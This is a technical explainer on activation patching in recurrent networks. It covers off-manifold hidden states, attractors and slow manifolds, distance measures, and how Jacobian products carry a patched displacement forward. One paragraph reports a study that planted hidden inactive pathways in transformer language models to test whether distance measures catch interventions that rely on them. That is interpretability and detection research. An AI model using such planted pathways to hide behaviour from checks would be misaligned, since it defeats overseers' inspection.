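# Off-manifold activation patching in recurrent hidden states

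## What does it mean to patch the hidden state of a recurrent network?

A recurrent neural network reads a sequence one item at a time and carries a vector of numbers, the hidden state, from each timestep to the next. Anything the network retains about earlier items must be stored in that vector. Activation patching is a method for finding out what the vector holds. A researcher pauses the network partway through a sequence, overwrites some of the numbers, usually with numbers saved while the same network was processing another sequence, and lets it continue. If the network then behaves as though it had read the other sequence, the overwritten numbers probably encoded the difference between the sequences that caused the change.

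The inference can go wrong because patching may put the network in a hidden state that it never reaches by itself. Researchers call such a state off-manifold. For now, this means that it lies away from the visited states, the hidden states that the network reaches on ordinary inputs without intervention. The behavior that follows may show how the network works, or only how it reacts to a state that never arose in training. Because a recurrent network feeds its state back into itself, this reaction can last for the rest of the sequence.

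### The recurrent update

Every recurrent network applies one rule over and over:

h(t+1) = F(h(t), x(t+1))

Here h(t) is the hidden state at timestep t, x(t+1) is the next input, such as a word, and F is a function whose weights are fixed after training. A second function computes an output from the new state. *Reverse engineering recurrent networks for sentiment classification reveals line attractor dynamics* (Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues, 2019) uses a single F to represent four different architectures. This shorthand is useful here because much of the reasoning about patches holds for any F.

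The architectures differ in how F computes the new state. A plain network multiplies the old state and the input by weight matrices, adds the results and squashes each number into a fixed range. A gated recurrent unit (GRU) computes a candidate for the new state and a set of gates, which are numbers between 0 and 1 that control how much of each old value is kept. A long short-term memory network (LSTM) also has gates but carries two vectors forward, so its hidden state is the pair. Grant, Goodman and McClelland (2025) joined the two vectors before patching them in *Emergent Symbol-like Number Variables in Artificial Neural Networks*. State-space networks have the simplest update. In the Mamba family of language models, the new state is a matrix A(t) times the old state plus a matrix B(t) times the input, in the notation of Wang and Reid's *Residual Streams Read, Recurrent States Remember*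 (2026). Both matrices can change from token to token. Such layers are in current use in NVIDIA's Nemotron 3.5 Lightning, which combines Mamba-2 layers with attention, the component through which a transformer uses information from earlier tokens.

All of these share a bottleneck. In a purely recurrent network, the past can influence the future only through h(t), so overwriting all of h(t) replaces everything the network retains. A transformer can also attend to earlier tokens. Grant and colleagues tried to transplant a running count from one sequence into another in both kinds of network. The transplant produced exactly the predicted output in about 95% of trials in GRUs and 99% in LSTMs, but in only 11 to 13% in two-layer transformers, which recomputed the count from the tokens at every step. A hybrid like Nemotron falls somewhere in between, because its attention layers store earlier context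 separately from the recurrent state.

### Patching, ablation and clamping

The task behind those figures will serve as a running example. The network reads some number of demonstration tokens, then a trigger token, and must produce the same number of response tokens followed by an end token. A hidden state of two numbers is enough: a count c and a phase p. Each demonstration token adds 1 to c, the trigger changes p from 0 to 1, and each response token subtracts 1 from c. While p is 1, the network emits a response token if c is above 0 and the end token if c is 0. After three demonstration tokens and the trigger, the state is (3, 1) and three responses follow. The hidden states of trained networks can follow a similar pattern. When Grant and colleagues projected the states of one GRU onto its two main directions of variation, the states moved step by step along a line during the demonstration,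 jumped sideways at the trigger, and moved back along a parallel line.

To *patch* a hidden state is to overwrite all or part of it once and then let the network continue. When the new values come from a second run of the same network on a different input, the patch is an *interchange intervention*. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, propose treating "activation patch" and "interchange intervention" as synonyms, but other writers also use "patching" for ablation.

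The procedure follows Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), *How to use and interpret activation patching*, but adds a choice of timestep. The experimenter runs the network on a source sequence and saves its state at some timestep u, then runs it on a target sequence up to timestep t, which may differ from u. The experimenter then overwrites the chosen part of the target state with the same part of the saved state, continues the run, and compares the network's outputs with those of the unpatched run.

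To *ablate* a unit or direction is to remove whatever it carries, by setting it to zero, to its average over many inputs, or to its value in a randomly chosen run. To *clamp* it is to hold it at a chosen value for many timesteps, undoing whatever the network writes there in between. On the counter, with three demonstration tokens and an intervention on c at the trigger, the outcomes are these:

| Intervention on c | Value written | Responses before the end token |
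|---|---|---|
| None | – | 3 |
| Patch from a run with five demonstration tokens | 5 | 5 |
| Zero ablation | 0 | 0 |
| Mean ablation | 10.5 | The network never stops |
| Ablation with a random run's value | 14 | 14 |
| Clamp for ten timesteps, then release | 3 | 12 |

Zero ablation was supposed to delete the count, but it set the count to zero instead. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that an activation of zero has no special meaning in general, and they regard the mean as only slightly more principled. The mean row shows why. If the number of demonstration tokens is evenly distributed from 1 to 20, the average count at the trigger is 10.5, which no sequence produces. Each response subtracts 1, so the count goes from 0.5 to −0.5 without ever equaling 0, and the network doesn't stop. If the stopping rule were "c is 0 or less", the network would stop after eleven responses. Both rules give identical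 behavior on every ordinary sequence, but the result of the ablation depends entirely on which one the network has.

Experiments on trained networks cover the same range. In *Unraveling the Hidden Dynamical Structure in Recurrent Neural Policies* (2026), patching the whole state of a recurrent policy (a network that chooses actions) with a stored, converged state cut the typical time to converge from about 250 steps to about 50. In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations* (2024), Csordás, Potts and colleagues patched part of a GRU's state after it had read a sequence, then had it generate a sequence from the edited state without otherwise changing the network. *Mechanistic Interpretability of RNNs emulating Hidden Markov Models* (2025) describes an ablation that suppressed selected units for 60 timesteps, which this report would call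 a clamp at zero. Wang and Reid's intervention on Mamba fits neither label well, because it adjusts the state at every position of the prompt without holding it at a constant value.

Trained networks also lack a unit labeled "count". In one small LSTM with 20 units, two units tracked the count closely, and Grant and colleagues swapped both of them between runs. The network then behaved as predicted in only 40% of trials. Their much higher figures came from distributed alignment search, a method that learns a rotation Q of the hidden state so that a few of the rotated coordinates carry the count. The patched state is then

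h′ = Q⁻¹[(I − D) Q h(target) + D Q h(source)]

where I is the identity matrix and D is a diagonal matrix with ones at the coordinates to be swapped and zeros elsewhere. In words: rotate both states, exchange the count coordinates, rotate back. Almost every unit may change a little as a result, even though the edit concerns a single quantity.

### Fixed points, attractors and basins

The rest of the vocabulary comes from dynamical systems theory and can be explained with a ball in a trough that has two dips separated by a hump, with enough friction that the ball soon comes to rest. A *fixed point* is a place where the ball stays put when left alone. For a network, it is a state h* that the update returns unchanged when there is no input, h* = F(h*, 0). The bottom of each dip is a fixed point and also an *attractor*, because the ball rolls back after a nudge. The top of the hump is a fixed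 point but not an attractor, because the slightest nudge sends the ball away. The *basin* of a dip is the whole stretch of trough from which the ball rolls into that dip, so a ball pushed over the hump comes to rest in the other dip.

If the floor of the trough is instead perfectly level from end to end, a ball pushed up the side rolls back down to the floor, but a ball pushed along the floor stays where the push left it. This is a *line attractor*. It suits a network that has to store a quantity, because position along the line can represent the amount. *Computation Through Neural Population Dynamics* (Vyas, Golub and colleagues, 2020), a review of such ideas in neuroscience, describes a single stable fixed point as the simplest model of memory and the line attractor as a way to accumulate input.

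Maheswaranathan and colleagues found an approximate line attractor in networks they had trained to judge whether a review is positive or negative. Words such as "amazing" pushed the state one way along the line, words such as "horrible" pushed it the other way, and neutral words hardly moved it. To find the line, they searched numerically for states that F leaves almost unchanged, and found about 500 in each network, spread along a curve. When they started the network from states seen on test reviews and gave it no further input, the state nearly stopped moving within a few steps. Both the search and this test began from visited states, or from states drawn to resemble them, so they don't show where a state patched far outside that region would go.

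### One network, two views

There are two ways to describe the network that a researcher is about to patch, and each makes something different look natural.

Unrolled over time, the network is a causal graph with one node per unit at each timestep and arrows from the nodes at time t to the nodes at time t+1. Separate nodes c(1), c(2) and c(3) remove the cycle that would appear if the count c, which influences itself, had only one node. *CITS* (2025), a paper on causal modeling of neural recordings, calls the version with one node per variable the rolled graph and the version with separate nodes for each timestep the unrolled graph. In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) define a hard intervention on such a graph as replacing the mechanism that computes a node with a constant. The node's usual causes then no longer affect it, while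 downstream nodes are still computed by their original mechanisms. *Outcome-Aware Agents* (2026) spells out that in a time-stepped system, the change affects other variables only from the next step on.

A patch fixes nodes at one timestep, while a clamp fixes the same unit's nodes at many timesteps. Geiger, Harding and Icard give an example of an intervention on a Turing machine, a simple model computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape. Their intervention corresponds to a clamp because it holds a tape cell at one value and prevents the machine from rewriting it. A patch would write the cell once, and the machine could later overwrite it.

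The graph permits any value at any node, so 10.5 is as valid as 3. An interchange intervention is stricter because it uses only values that occur on actual inputs, but this restriction applies only to the part being swapped. Suppose the counter's state had a third number, n, the total of demonstration tokens read. On ordinary sequences, c never exceeds n. Patching c = 5 into a run with n = 3 therefore creates a combination that no sequence produces, even though each value occurs separately. Grant, Goodman and McClelland faced a related problem with an algorithm that keeps separate counts of demonstration and response tokens. They discarded swaps that would have resulted in more responses than demonstrations in the response phase.

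Viewed as a dynamical system, the same network maintains some states but not others. If we write 10.5 into the counter described above, the extra half stays indefinitely, because the rule only adds and subtracts 1. A different counter might round c to a whole number before each update. It would behave identically on every ordinary sequence, but it would turn 10.5 into 10 or 11 at the next step and finish normally. In terms of the trough, the original counter has a level floor, while the rounding counter has a dip at every whole number. Both counters have the same causal graph, so predicting what a patch will do also requires knowing the shape of F around the patched state.

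### What feedback adds

Unnatural states are also a concern in networks without recurrence. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) point out in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* that patching experiments assume the states they create are realistic for the network, and that researchers often don't test this assumption. In a feedforward network, where layers follow one another without loops, the patch at least has only a brief effect. If someone patches layer 4 of a 12-layer network, the altered activation passes through the remaining eight layers once to produce the network's answer, and it doesn't affect the next input.

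A recurrent network has no such end point. Write h′(t) for the patched state and h(t) for the state of the same run without the patch. Their difference, d(t) = h′(t) − h(t), is the displacement, and one step later it is

d(t+1) = F(h′(t), x(t+1)) − F(h(t), x(t+1))

The result goes back into F, and so on until the sequence ends. A state patched at timestep 10 of a 200-token sequence goes through the same function 190 times, each time with a new input. At each step, the network may pull the state back toward visited states or carry it further away, so the apparent effect of a patch can depend on when it is measured. The counter patched to 10.5 emits ten ordinary response tokens, and an experimenter who checked only those would conclude that it had handled the unusual count without trouble.

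## What is the manifold, and when is a patched state off it?

A count of 10.5 is easy to recognize as unnatural because the counter only takes whole-number values. A trained network may have hundreds of units and no such rule to check against, so anyone who calls a patched state off-manifold first has to decide which manifold they mean. Researchers use "manifold" for three different sets of states.

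One definition of the manifold is the set of states that the system visits. *Navigating the Neural Space in Search of the Neural Code* (Jazayeri and Afraz, 2017) defines the "intrinsic manifold" of a group of neurons as the activity patterns they show during a task. In mathematics, a manifold is a smooth curve, surface or higher-dimensional equivalent, but Jazayeri and Afraz say that they imply nothing about continuity or shape, so a set of separate points also qualifies.

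Others mean the *PCA subspace*, a flat approximation to the visited states. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions along which these states vary most, and the researcher keeps the top few. In the sentiment networks of Maheswaranathan and colleagues, two or three directions accounted for about 90% of the variance.

The attractor manifold is the set of states to which the dynamics return nearby states, like the level floor of the trough. It depends on the update rule F, not on which inputs a researcher ran.

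A network of two units is enough to pull the three apart. Ságodi, Martín-Sánchez and colleagues (2024), in *Back to the Continuous Attractor*, use one whose rule gives a rate of change instead of a next state:

dh₁/dt = −h₁ + max(0, 1 − h₂)

dh₂/dt = −h₂ + max(0, 1 − h₁)

As long as neither unit exceeds 1, both rates of change equal 1 − h₁ − h₂. The state therefore stays constant wherever the two units add up to 1, and these points form a line attractor from (1, 0) to (0, 1). From a nearby point off the line, both units rise or fall by the same amount until they add up to 1. The difference between them doesn't change, so the network can use it to store a quantity.

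Now suppose that the task only uses the middle of the line, from (0.3, 0.7) to (0.7, 0.3), and that one rare input moves the state from (0.5, 0.5) to (0.6, 0.6), after which it gradually returns. PCA on these states finds the direction of the line. The state (0.9, 0.1) then lies on the attractor manifold and in the PCA subspace, but the network never visits it. The network does visit (0.6, 0.6), which lies off both. If the attractor were a ring, its center would lie in the PCA subspace but not on the attractor, and the network would not visit it.

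### Finding the attractor in a trained network

In the two-unit network, the attractor can be read off the equations. In the sentiment networks, Maheswaranathan and colleagues' numerical search minimized the quantity

q = (1/N) ‖h − F(h, 0)‖²

where N is the number of units. This is the average squared change per unit when the network takes one step without input, and it is zero at a fixed point. From each starting state, they adjusted h by gradient descent, leaving the weights alone, until q was as small as they could make it. They counted a state as a fixed point if q fell below 10⁻⁸, which corresponds to a typical change of less than 0.0001 per unit per step. Even if such a drift always went in the same direction, it would move a typical unit by less than 0.02 over a Yelp review of average length, about 175 words.

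The main direction of the curve of fixed points matched the weights that turn the hidden state into a verdict. A projection onto a few principal components can make a tangled set of points look like a curve, but a one-dimensional coordinate fitted to the points in the full state space agreed with the projection.

Mostly indirect evidence in the 2019 paper suggests that the running state is usually near this curve. Without input, the state was often moving slowly from the start, and it came almost to rest, as described earlier. A linear approximation built at the nearest fixed point predicted the next state with an error of around 10%.

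The hidden state isn't always near the line. In *How recurrent networks implement contextual processing in sentiment analysis*, Maheswaranathan and Sussillo (2020) followed a GRU's state after single words. "Not" and "extremely" pushed the state away from the line, and it took 5 to 10 steps to return. During that time, the network processed the next words differently, so that "bad" after "not" counted in the review's favor. These excursions ran along directions outside the plane of the top two principal components. When the researchers projected them out of the state at every timestep, the network lost its handling of context but could still add up positive and negative words. The learned initial state also lies far from the line and, much like "extremely", gives extra weight to the opening words.

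A researcher who equated the manifold with the line attractor, or with the plane of the top two components, would therefore classify the state after "not" as off-manifold, although the network enters it during ordinary reviews and cannot process them correctly without it. Ceni, Ashwin and Livi (2019), in *Interpreting recurrent neural networks behaviour via excitable network attractors*, report something similar in a network whose task was to store the latest signal on each of two input channels. Its activity was usually low-dimensional, but it briefly used extra dimensions when it switched between memories. They warn against choosing dimensions only by the variance they explain. Brain experiments, discussed later, also suggest that high-variance directions need not drive the dynamics.

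The search sets the input to zero in F(h, 0), so it finds where the state would settle if no more words came, but while the network is reading, a word arrives at every step. Marraffa, Krause and colleagues (2025), in *Data-Driven Reduced Modeling of Recurrent Neural Networks*, reanalyzed a 100-unit decision-making network in which earlier work had described a line attractor. Without sensory input, they found a slow curve leading to a stable fixed point. With sensory input, the curve contained two stable fixed points, one for each decision, and an unstable one between them whose position depended on the input. The curve itself changed smoothly. So an attractor manifold is specific to an input, and a patched state can lie in one basin under one input and in another under the next.

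### What survives when a line attractor breaks

An exact line attractor needs precisely tuned weights. In the two-unit network, each unit inhibits the other with a weight of −1. If both weights change to −0.99, the difference between the units shrinks by about 1% per unit of time, and every state eventually settles at a single fixed point in the middle. If they change to −1.01, the difference grows, and the state drifts slowly toward one end of the line. Almost any change to the weights causes similar drift, because the network can hold any value along the line indefinitely only if the drift is exactly zero everywhere on it. Neither training by gradient descent nor a brain with fluctuating synapses has a realistic chance of meeting that condition.

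The line still attracts states, though. With weights of −0.99, a state off the line loses about 86% of its distance from it in one unit of time. Movement along the line is about 200 times slower, so a stored difference of 0.4 shrinks to 0.36 after 10 units of time and to 0.15 after 100.

Ságodi and colleagues use a theorem about persistent manifolds to show that this is the general case. The theorem applies to a bounded continuous attractor that pulls in nearby states at a rate above some positive minimum. After any sufficiently small, smooth change to the dynamics, a manifold of the same shape remains close to the original. It still attracts nearby states, but states on it now drift slowly along it and can leave it only at an edge. They call this a *slow manifold*. They also show that the error after time t, averaged over starting points, is at most t times the fastest drift on the manifold.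 In the example, the fastest drift is about 0.007, so the average error after 10 units of time can't exceed about 0.07.

The pattern appears in models and in trained networks. One model of how fruit flies keep track of their heading has six neurons and a ring of fixed points. When Ságodi and colleagues added random noise to its weights, the ring broke up into between 2 and 12 isolated fixed points, but an attracting ring still connected them. They then trained plain networks, GRUs and LSTMs to remember an angle. Every solution they examined had a slow manifold with the same circular shape as the remembered angle, usually a ring with separate fixed points on it. They had added noise to the hidden state during training, which pushes a network toward solutions that correct small errors, so networks trained without noise might be less uniform. *Divisive Normalization Shapes Low-Rank Slow Manifolds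 for Continuous Working Memory* (2026) reports very slow drift, with a maximum speed of 10⁻³ to 10⁻⁴, in networks whose units scale one another's activity. By the same bound, their average error is at most 0.1 over the first 100 units of time.

Whether a patched state counts as on the attractor manifold therefore depends on the time span considered. Some of Ságodi and colleagues' networks performed about equally well over the 256 steps of their training task but had different numbers of fixed points, and so forgot very different amounts in longer runs. A value patched into two such networks might look equally permanent in a short test.

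### One manifold per timestep

Whether a patched state is on the manifold can also depend on the timestep. Jazayeri and Afraz imagine a trial that passes through states A1, A2, A3 and so on, and a perturbation that moves the activity straight from A3 to A10. Both states are visited in ordinary trials, so the jump stays on the manifold if all timesteps share one, even though no ordinary trial goes directly from A3 to A10. They propose treating time as an extra axis, which gives one manifold per timestep. A patched state is then on the manifold only if the system visits it at that timestep.

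For example, the counter can have read at most three demonstration tokens after three timesteps, so a count of 10 can occur naturally at step 10 but not at step 3.

How much this matters in an artificial network depends on how much of the state the patch replaces. F does not depend on the time step, so if a researcher overwrites the whole hidden state at step 3 with one from step 10, a purely recurrent network continues exactly as it would from step 10 given the same remaining inputs. Only the combination of the patched state and those inputs may be new. For example, if 17 more demonstration tokens follow, the count reaches 27, although the training sequences stopped at 20. A partial patch is riskier because the unpatched units may still encode the earlier time. In a hybrid such as Nemotron, even a complete patch of the recurrent state is partial in this sense, since the attention layers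 still hold the context from step 3.

### Why mixing two natural states can produce an unnatural one

A patched state can be unnatural even when all its values come from real runs at the right timestep. Grant and colleagues prove this with a simple geometric case in their paper on divergent representations.

Let the visited states fill a disc of radius r around the origin. Take a source state (u₁, u₂) and a target state (v₁, v₂), both in the disc, and overwrite the target's first coordinate with the source's. The result is (u₁, v₂), whose squared distance from the center is u₁² + v₂². Whenever this exceeds r², the patched state is outside the disc. The worst case has the source at (r, 0) and the target at (0, r). The patched state is then (r, r), and its distance from the center is

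√(r² + r²) = r√2 ≈ 1.41r

With r = 1, two states at distance 1 from the center can combine into a patched state at distance 1.41, but such a pair is extreme. If the states fill the disc evenly, about 9.5% of random pairs produce a patched state outside it.

The problem is much worse on a ring, because almost every swap moves the state off the ring, either inward or outward. Combining the first coordinate of a source at (0, 1) with the second coordinate of a target at (1, 0) gives (0, 0), the center of the ring. If the network stores a direction as an angle around the ring, that state encodes no direction. Similarly, on the two-unit line attractor, copying the first unit from (0.7, 0.3) into (0.3, 0.7) gives (0.7, 0.7), which slides back to the line at (0.5, 0.5). The source stored a difference of 0.4 between the units and the target stored −0.4, but the patched network ends up storing 0.

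Grant and colleagues prove that swaps always stay inside a set if and only if it contains every combination of the values that its coordinates take separately. If every swap stays inside, the set must contain all these combinations, because patching in one coordinate after another can build any of them. Among convex sets, meaning those that contain the straight line between any two of their points, only boxes with sides parallel to the axes meet this condition. The two-number counter also meets it, although its states are separate points, because every count from 0 to 20 occurs in both phases. If the total n is added as a third number, the counter no longer meets the condition, since c can't exceed n.

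Whether a patch stays on the manifold depends on the axes along which it swaps values. Distributed alignment search rotates the state first, so its patches stay on the manifold if the visited states form a box in the rotated coordinates. This requires the swapped quantities to vary independently of everything else. Rotation doesn't help with a disc, because a disc keeps the same shape however it is rotated. The proposition is only about geometry, and the network may still respond normally to a state outside the disc.

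### Measuring the distance

Different measures of distance rely on different meanings of the manifold. *Nearest-neighbor distance* is the distance from the patched state to the closest recorded visited state. The *PCA residual* is the length of the part of the state that sticks out of the PCA subspace. The *speed of the flow* is how fast the state moves without input, which is what q captures in squared form. In the two-unit network they give these values:

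| State | Nearest visited state | PCA residual | Speed of flow |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.6, 0.4), at rest during the task | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (0.6, 0.6), visited briefly after an input | 0 | 0.14 | 0.28 |
| (0.9, 0.1), on the attractor but never visited | 0.28 | 0 | 0 |
| (0.7, 0.7), produced by the patch | 0.14 | 0.28 | 0.57 |

Only the nearest-neighbor distance separates the visited states from the others, and it works here because the record of visited states is complete. In practice the record is a sample, and in a space of hundreds of dimensions, even a natural state may be far from its nearest recorded neighbor. The distance is therefore of little use until it is compared with the same distance for natural states left out of the record.

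The PCA residual misses (0.9, 0.1) and flags (0.6, 0.6), the counterpart of the state after "not". Grant and colleagues use a local version, which fits a small flat patch to each recorded state's neighbors. This version handles curves and would flag a state at the center of a ring, but it assigns zero distance to a state beyond the end of a straight line. Speed also misses unvisited fixed points, including unstable ones like the top of the hump in the trough, and it flags any natural state that is still changing. It also requires a cutoff for what counts as slow, which Marraffa and colleagues criticize as subjective, although Maheswaranathan and colleagues got similar results with other cutoffs.

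*Earth mover's distance* compares whole collections of states. It is the smallest average distance the patched states would have to move to match the natural ones. Grant and colleagues applied it to three kinds of intervention on language models and found that intervened states differed from natural states more than natural states differed from one another. Because the distance is an average, it may not distinguish one patch in a hundred that lands 10 units away from a hundred patches that each land 0.1 away. It also ignores context. If an experimenter swaps the complete states of two runs, the distance is zero because the collection is unchanged, even though each state is now paired with the other run's inputs.

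Any of these numbers can be judged against natural variation. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) compares intervened activations in a Gemma 3 language model with the spread among 3,000 ordinary trials. The cosine similarity between intervened and original activations stayed above 0.99, which the paper describes as well within the natural range. But the middle 90% of that range began at 0.997, so a bound of 0.99 doesn't quite establish the claim. The paper's comparison of two neighboring token positions is more useful. Interventions moved the activations about equally far at both positions but had markedly different effects on the model's stated confidence, so distance alone didn't predict the effect.

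Distance from the natural states can even rank interventions in the wrong order. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) planted hidden pathways (circuits that stay inactive on ordinary prompts) in four transformer language models, so they knew which successful interventions relied on a planted pathway. They then scored how well distance identified those interventions, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. On a task about gendered pronouns, nearest-neighbor and local PCA distances scored between 0.21 and 0.46, because the interventions that succeeded through a planted pathway tended to lie closer to the natural states than the genuine successes did. This may be because a planted pathway lets a small, typical-looking change alter the decision. In a small synthetic network, when these measures were set to catch 90% of the harmful cases, they also flagged more than 90% of the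 displacements that had no effect on the computation.

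## How does a displacement change over the following timesteps?

How much of a patch's displacement of the hidden state remains ten timesteps later depends on the direction of the displacement and on what the update rule F does to it. The initial size of the displacement is a poor predictor of how much will remain. For small displacements, a short calculation gives the remaining amount.

### A product of Jacobians

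If d(t), the displacement just after a patch, is small, each unit's next value changes roughly in proportion to the changes that the patch made. The Jacobian J(t) is the table of these proportions. Its entry in row i and column j is the change in unit i at the next step per unit of change in unit j now, so

d(t+1) ≈ J(t) d(t)

The following step multiplies the result by J(t+1), and so on. After k steps,

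d(t+k) ≈ J(t+k−1) ··· J(t+1) J(t) d(t)

The Jacobians are evaluated at the states and inputs of the unpatched run. Their order matters because swapping two factors generally changes a matrix product. *Controlling Transient Amplification Improves Long-horizon Rollouts* (Pervez and Locatello, 2026) derives the same product for the prediction errors of neural networks that simulate weather and other physical systems by taking their own outputs as inputs. The formula also applies to patches because it only concerns the difference between two runs.

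Chen and Liu (2026), in *Compact but Moving*, tested the Jacobian product on real patches. Their GRU-based networks had hidden states of 192 numbers and predicted how two discs move and collide. They patched the state along four fixed directions to change a disc's velocity. One step later, only 1 to 14% of the squared displacement still lay in those directions, depending on the network. The Jacobian product maps the four directions to new ones at every step, and these contained 87 to 97% of the displacement after one step and 88 to 98% after twelve. Measuring only the original directions would therefore have wrongly suggested that the patch had almost disappeared.

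### A line attractor with two variables

The simplest case is a network with the same Jacobian at every step. Take a hidden state of two numbers, x and y, and

J = [[1, 0.5], [0, 0.5]]

The next x is x + 0.5y and the next y is 0.5y. The output depends only on x. The update is linear, so the Jacobian rule is exact here. Without input, y decays to 0 and x then stays constant, which makes the x-axis a line attractor.

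Now suppose we patch y by adding 1. The output doesn't change at first, because it doesn't depend directly on y. It has changed by 0.5 after one step, 0.75 after two and 0.875 after three, and the change approaches 1 as y decays to 0. The state returns to the attractor manifold, but at a different place, so the stored value is permanently off by 1. Someone who checked the output right after the patch would conclude that y is irrelevant, and someone who checked only whether the state returned to the manifold might conclude that the network had repaired the change.

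Each step moves half of y into x, so the update leaves the sum x + y unchanged. Since y decays to 0, x approaches the value the sum had just after the patch. The lasting shift in x is therefore the displacement in x plus the displacement in y, or (1, 1) · d. The row vector (1, 1) is a *left eigenvector* of J because multiplying it by J on the right leaves it unchanged. The lasting shift points along the corresponding *right eigenvector*, (1, 0), which is the direction of the line.

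| Patch (x, y) | Output change at once | After 1 step | After 3 steps | In the long run | Orthogonal projection onto the line |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| (0, 1) | 0 | 0.5 | 0.875 | 1 | 0 |
| (1, 1) | 1 | 1.5 | 1.875 | 2 | 1 |
| (1, −1) | 1 | 0.5 | 0.125 | 0 | 1 |

An *oblique projection* correctly splits a displacement into a part along the manifold and a part off it. It slides the state onto the line along (1, −1), the other right eigenvector, and the component in that direction halves at every step. The last column uses a perpendicular projection instead, which gives the wrong lasting shift for three of the four patches. A patch along (1, −1) changes the output immediately, but its effect then decays to zero, even though half of its squared length lies along the line.

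Orthogonal projection is correct when the left and right eigenvectors point the same way. They do in the two-unit line attractor described earlier, because each unit inhibits the other equally. Ságodi and colleagues give its eigenvalues as 0 along the line and −2 across it. In continuous time, a displacement persists if its eigenvalue is 0 and shrinks if its eigenvalue is negative, which is why the patched state (0.7, 0.7) moved straight back to (0.5, 0.5).

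In the example above, the patch (0, 1) is exactly orthogonal to the line, but all of it ends up in the stored value. If independent noise of variance 1 is added once to each of x and y, the stored value ends up with a variance of 2, instead of the 1 it would have if the network corrected orthogonal noise. *Attractor and integrator networks in the brain* (2021) describes continuous attractors as correcting all noise orthogonal to the manifold, which is not true in this example.

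For a larger network with a fixed Jacobian, each eigenvalue λₐ has a left eigenvector ℓₐ and a right eigenvector rₐ, scaled so that ℓₐ · rₐ = 1, and

d(t+k) ≈ Σₐ λₐᵏ (ℓₐ · d(t)) rₐ

Parts of the displacement with an eigenvalue of 1 persist, those with a smaller one shrink, and those with a larger one grow. Maheswaranathan and colleagues, who used this formula for the effects of words, converted each eigenvalue into a time constant, 1/|ln |λ||, which is the number of steps a shrinking part takes to fall to about 37% of its size. An eigenvalue of 0.5 gives 1.4 steps, 0.99 gives about 100, and 0.999 gives about 1,000. Their sentiment network had one direction with a time constant of around 1,000 words and two with time constants of around 100, so the parts of a displacement could not be clearly separated into those that persist and those that fade over a 175-word review.

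The same is true of slow manifolds. If the 1 in the example's Jacobian becomes 0.99 and we patch y by 1, the change in the output peaks at 0.94 at the sixth step and then slowly fades.

### Ordinary inputs take the same route

An ordinary input also displaces the state, and the recurrent dynamics carry that displacement forward as they would a patch. Maheswaranathan and colleagues calculated the lasting part of each word's effect by multiplying the word's immediate push on the state by the left eigenvector of the slowest direction. The result separated positive, negative and neutral words, and the matching right eigenvector pointed along the line of fixed points. The left eigenvector therefore determines how much each word adds to the network's running total, which is stored along the right eigenvector.

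In the two-variable network, a word that pushes the state by (0, 1) adds 1 to the total after a delay, while a word that pushes it by (1, −1) briefly disturbs the output but has no lasting effect. A patch that adds 1 to y has the same effect as the first word. It moves the state off the attractor manifold, but if words like the first are common, the state stays among those the network normally visits, and the delayed output is part of the network's normal behavior.

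*Individual variability of neural computations underlying flexible decisions* (Pagan, Tang and colleagues, 2024) uses the same reasoning to analyze how an integrating network can ignore irrelevant input. Rats heard pulses that came from the left or right and were high or low in pitch, and a cue told them which feature to judge. The paper shows that a network with a line attractor can ignore the irrelevant feature by changing any of three things between contexts: how far a pulse pushes the state along the line, how far it pushes the state off the line, or the left eigenvector, which the paper calls the selection vector. If only the push along the line changes, the state's position along the line differs between contexts immediately. If only one of the other two changes, that difference starts at zero and grows as the state relaxes, like the 0, 0.5, 0.75 in the example.

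The left eigenvector can change in the two-variable network too. If the 0.5 in the upper right corner of J becomes 0, the line stays where it was, but the left eigenvector turns from (1, 1) to (1, 0), and a pulse into y no longer changes the total. *Inferring context-dependent computations through linear approximations of prefrontal cortex dynamics* describes this as the mechanism in recurrent networks trained on such tasks. The line keeps its direction while the left eigenvector turns until it is orthogonal to the irrelevant input. Whether a given patch lasts can therefore depend on the context.

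This affects which part of the state a researcher should swap. Suppose the source run is at (2, 1) and will settle at 3, while the target run is at (0, 0). Copying x, which is both the output and the position along the line, produces the state (2, 0), which settles at 2. Copying the sum x + y while keeping the target's difference x − y produces the state (1.5, 1.5), which settles at 3. If a method such as distributed alignment search scores patches by later outputs, it should therefore find the direction of the left eigenvector, not the direction of the line.

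The effect of a random patch is a poor guide to the effect of a chosen one. *Cell-type-specific population dynamics of diverse reward computations* uses a line attractor model of neurons in the habenula, a small brain region, to predict that a push in a random direction should leave almost no lasting shift, because a random direction in a high-dimensional space is almost orthogonal to the selection vector. With 100 neurons and a selection vector of length 1, a random push of length 1 typically leaves a shift of about 0.1. But the selection vector gets longer as its angle to the line increases. At 80 degrees its length is 5.8, and the typical shift is 0.58.

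A push can also be highly visible and still leave little behind, like the patch along (1, −1). Schuessler, Mastrogiuseppe and colleagues, in *Aligned and oblique dynamics in recurrent neural networks*, pushed the state of networks that generate a rotating signal and compared each with an unperturbed copy. In a network with large output weights, a push along those weights deflected the output strongly but had little long-term effect. A push along the main directions of variation shifted the timing of the rotation for good. (Their "oblique" refers to the angle between the output weights and the main directions of variation, not to the projection described above.)

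### How a stable network can enlarge a patch

In the line-attractor example, a patch of length 1 in the direction (1, 1) settles at a displacement of length 1.41, so it grows although no eigenvalue exceeds 1. A displacement can even grow for a while when every eigenvalue is below 1 and it is bound to disappear in the end. Take

J = [[0.9, 2], [0, 0.5]]

with eigenvalues 0.9 and 0.5. Patching y by 1 changes x by 2 after one step, by 2.8 after two and by 3.02 after three. Then the decline begins, but it takes until step 16 for the displacement to become smaller than the original patch.

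The displacement grows because the eigenvectors, (1, 0) and (−5, 1), lie along lines only 11 degrees apart. The patch (0, 1) is the sum of 5 × (1, 0) and (−5, 1), two long vectors that almost cancel. The second halves at every step while the first shrinks by only a tenth, so the second cancels less and less of the first, and their sum grows at first. In a *normal* matrix, one for which JᵀJ = JJᵀ, the eigenvectors are at right angles and cannot cancel like this. If all its eigenvalues are below 1 in magnitude, every displacement shrinks from the start. This growth is therefore called *non-normal amplification*.

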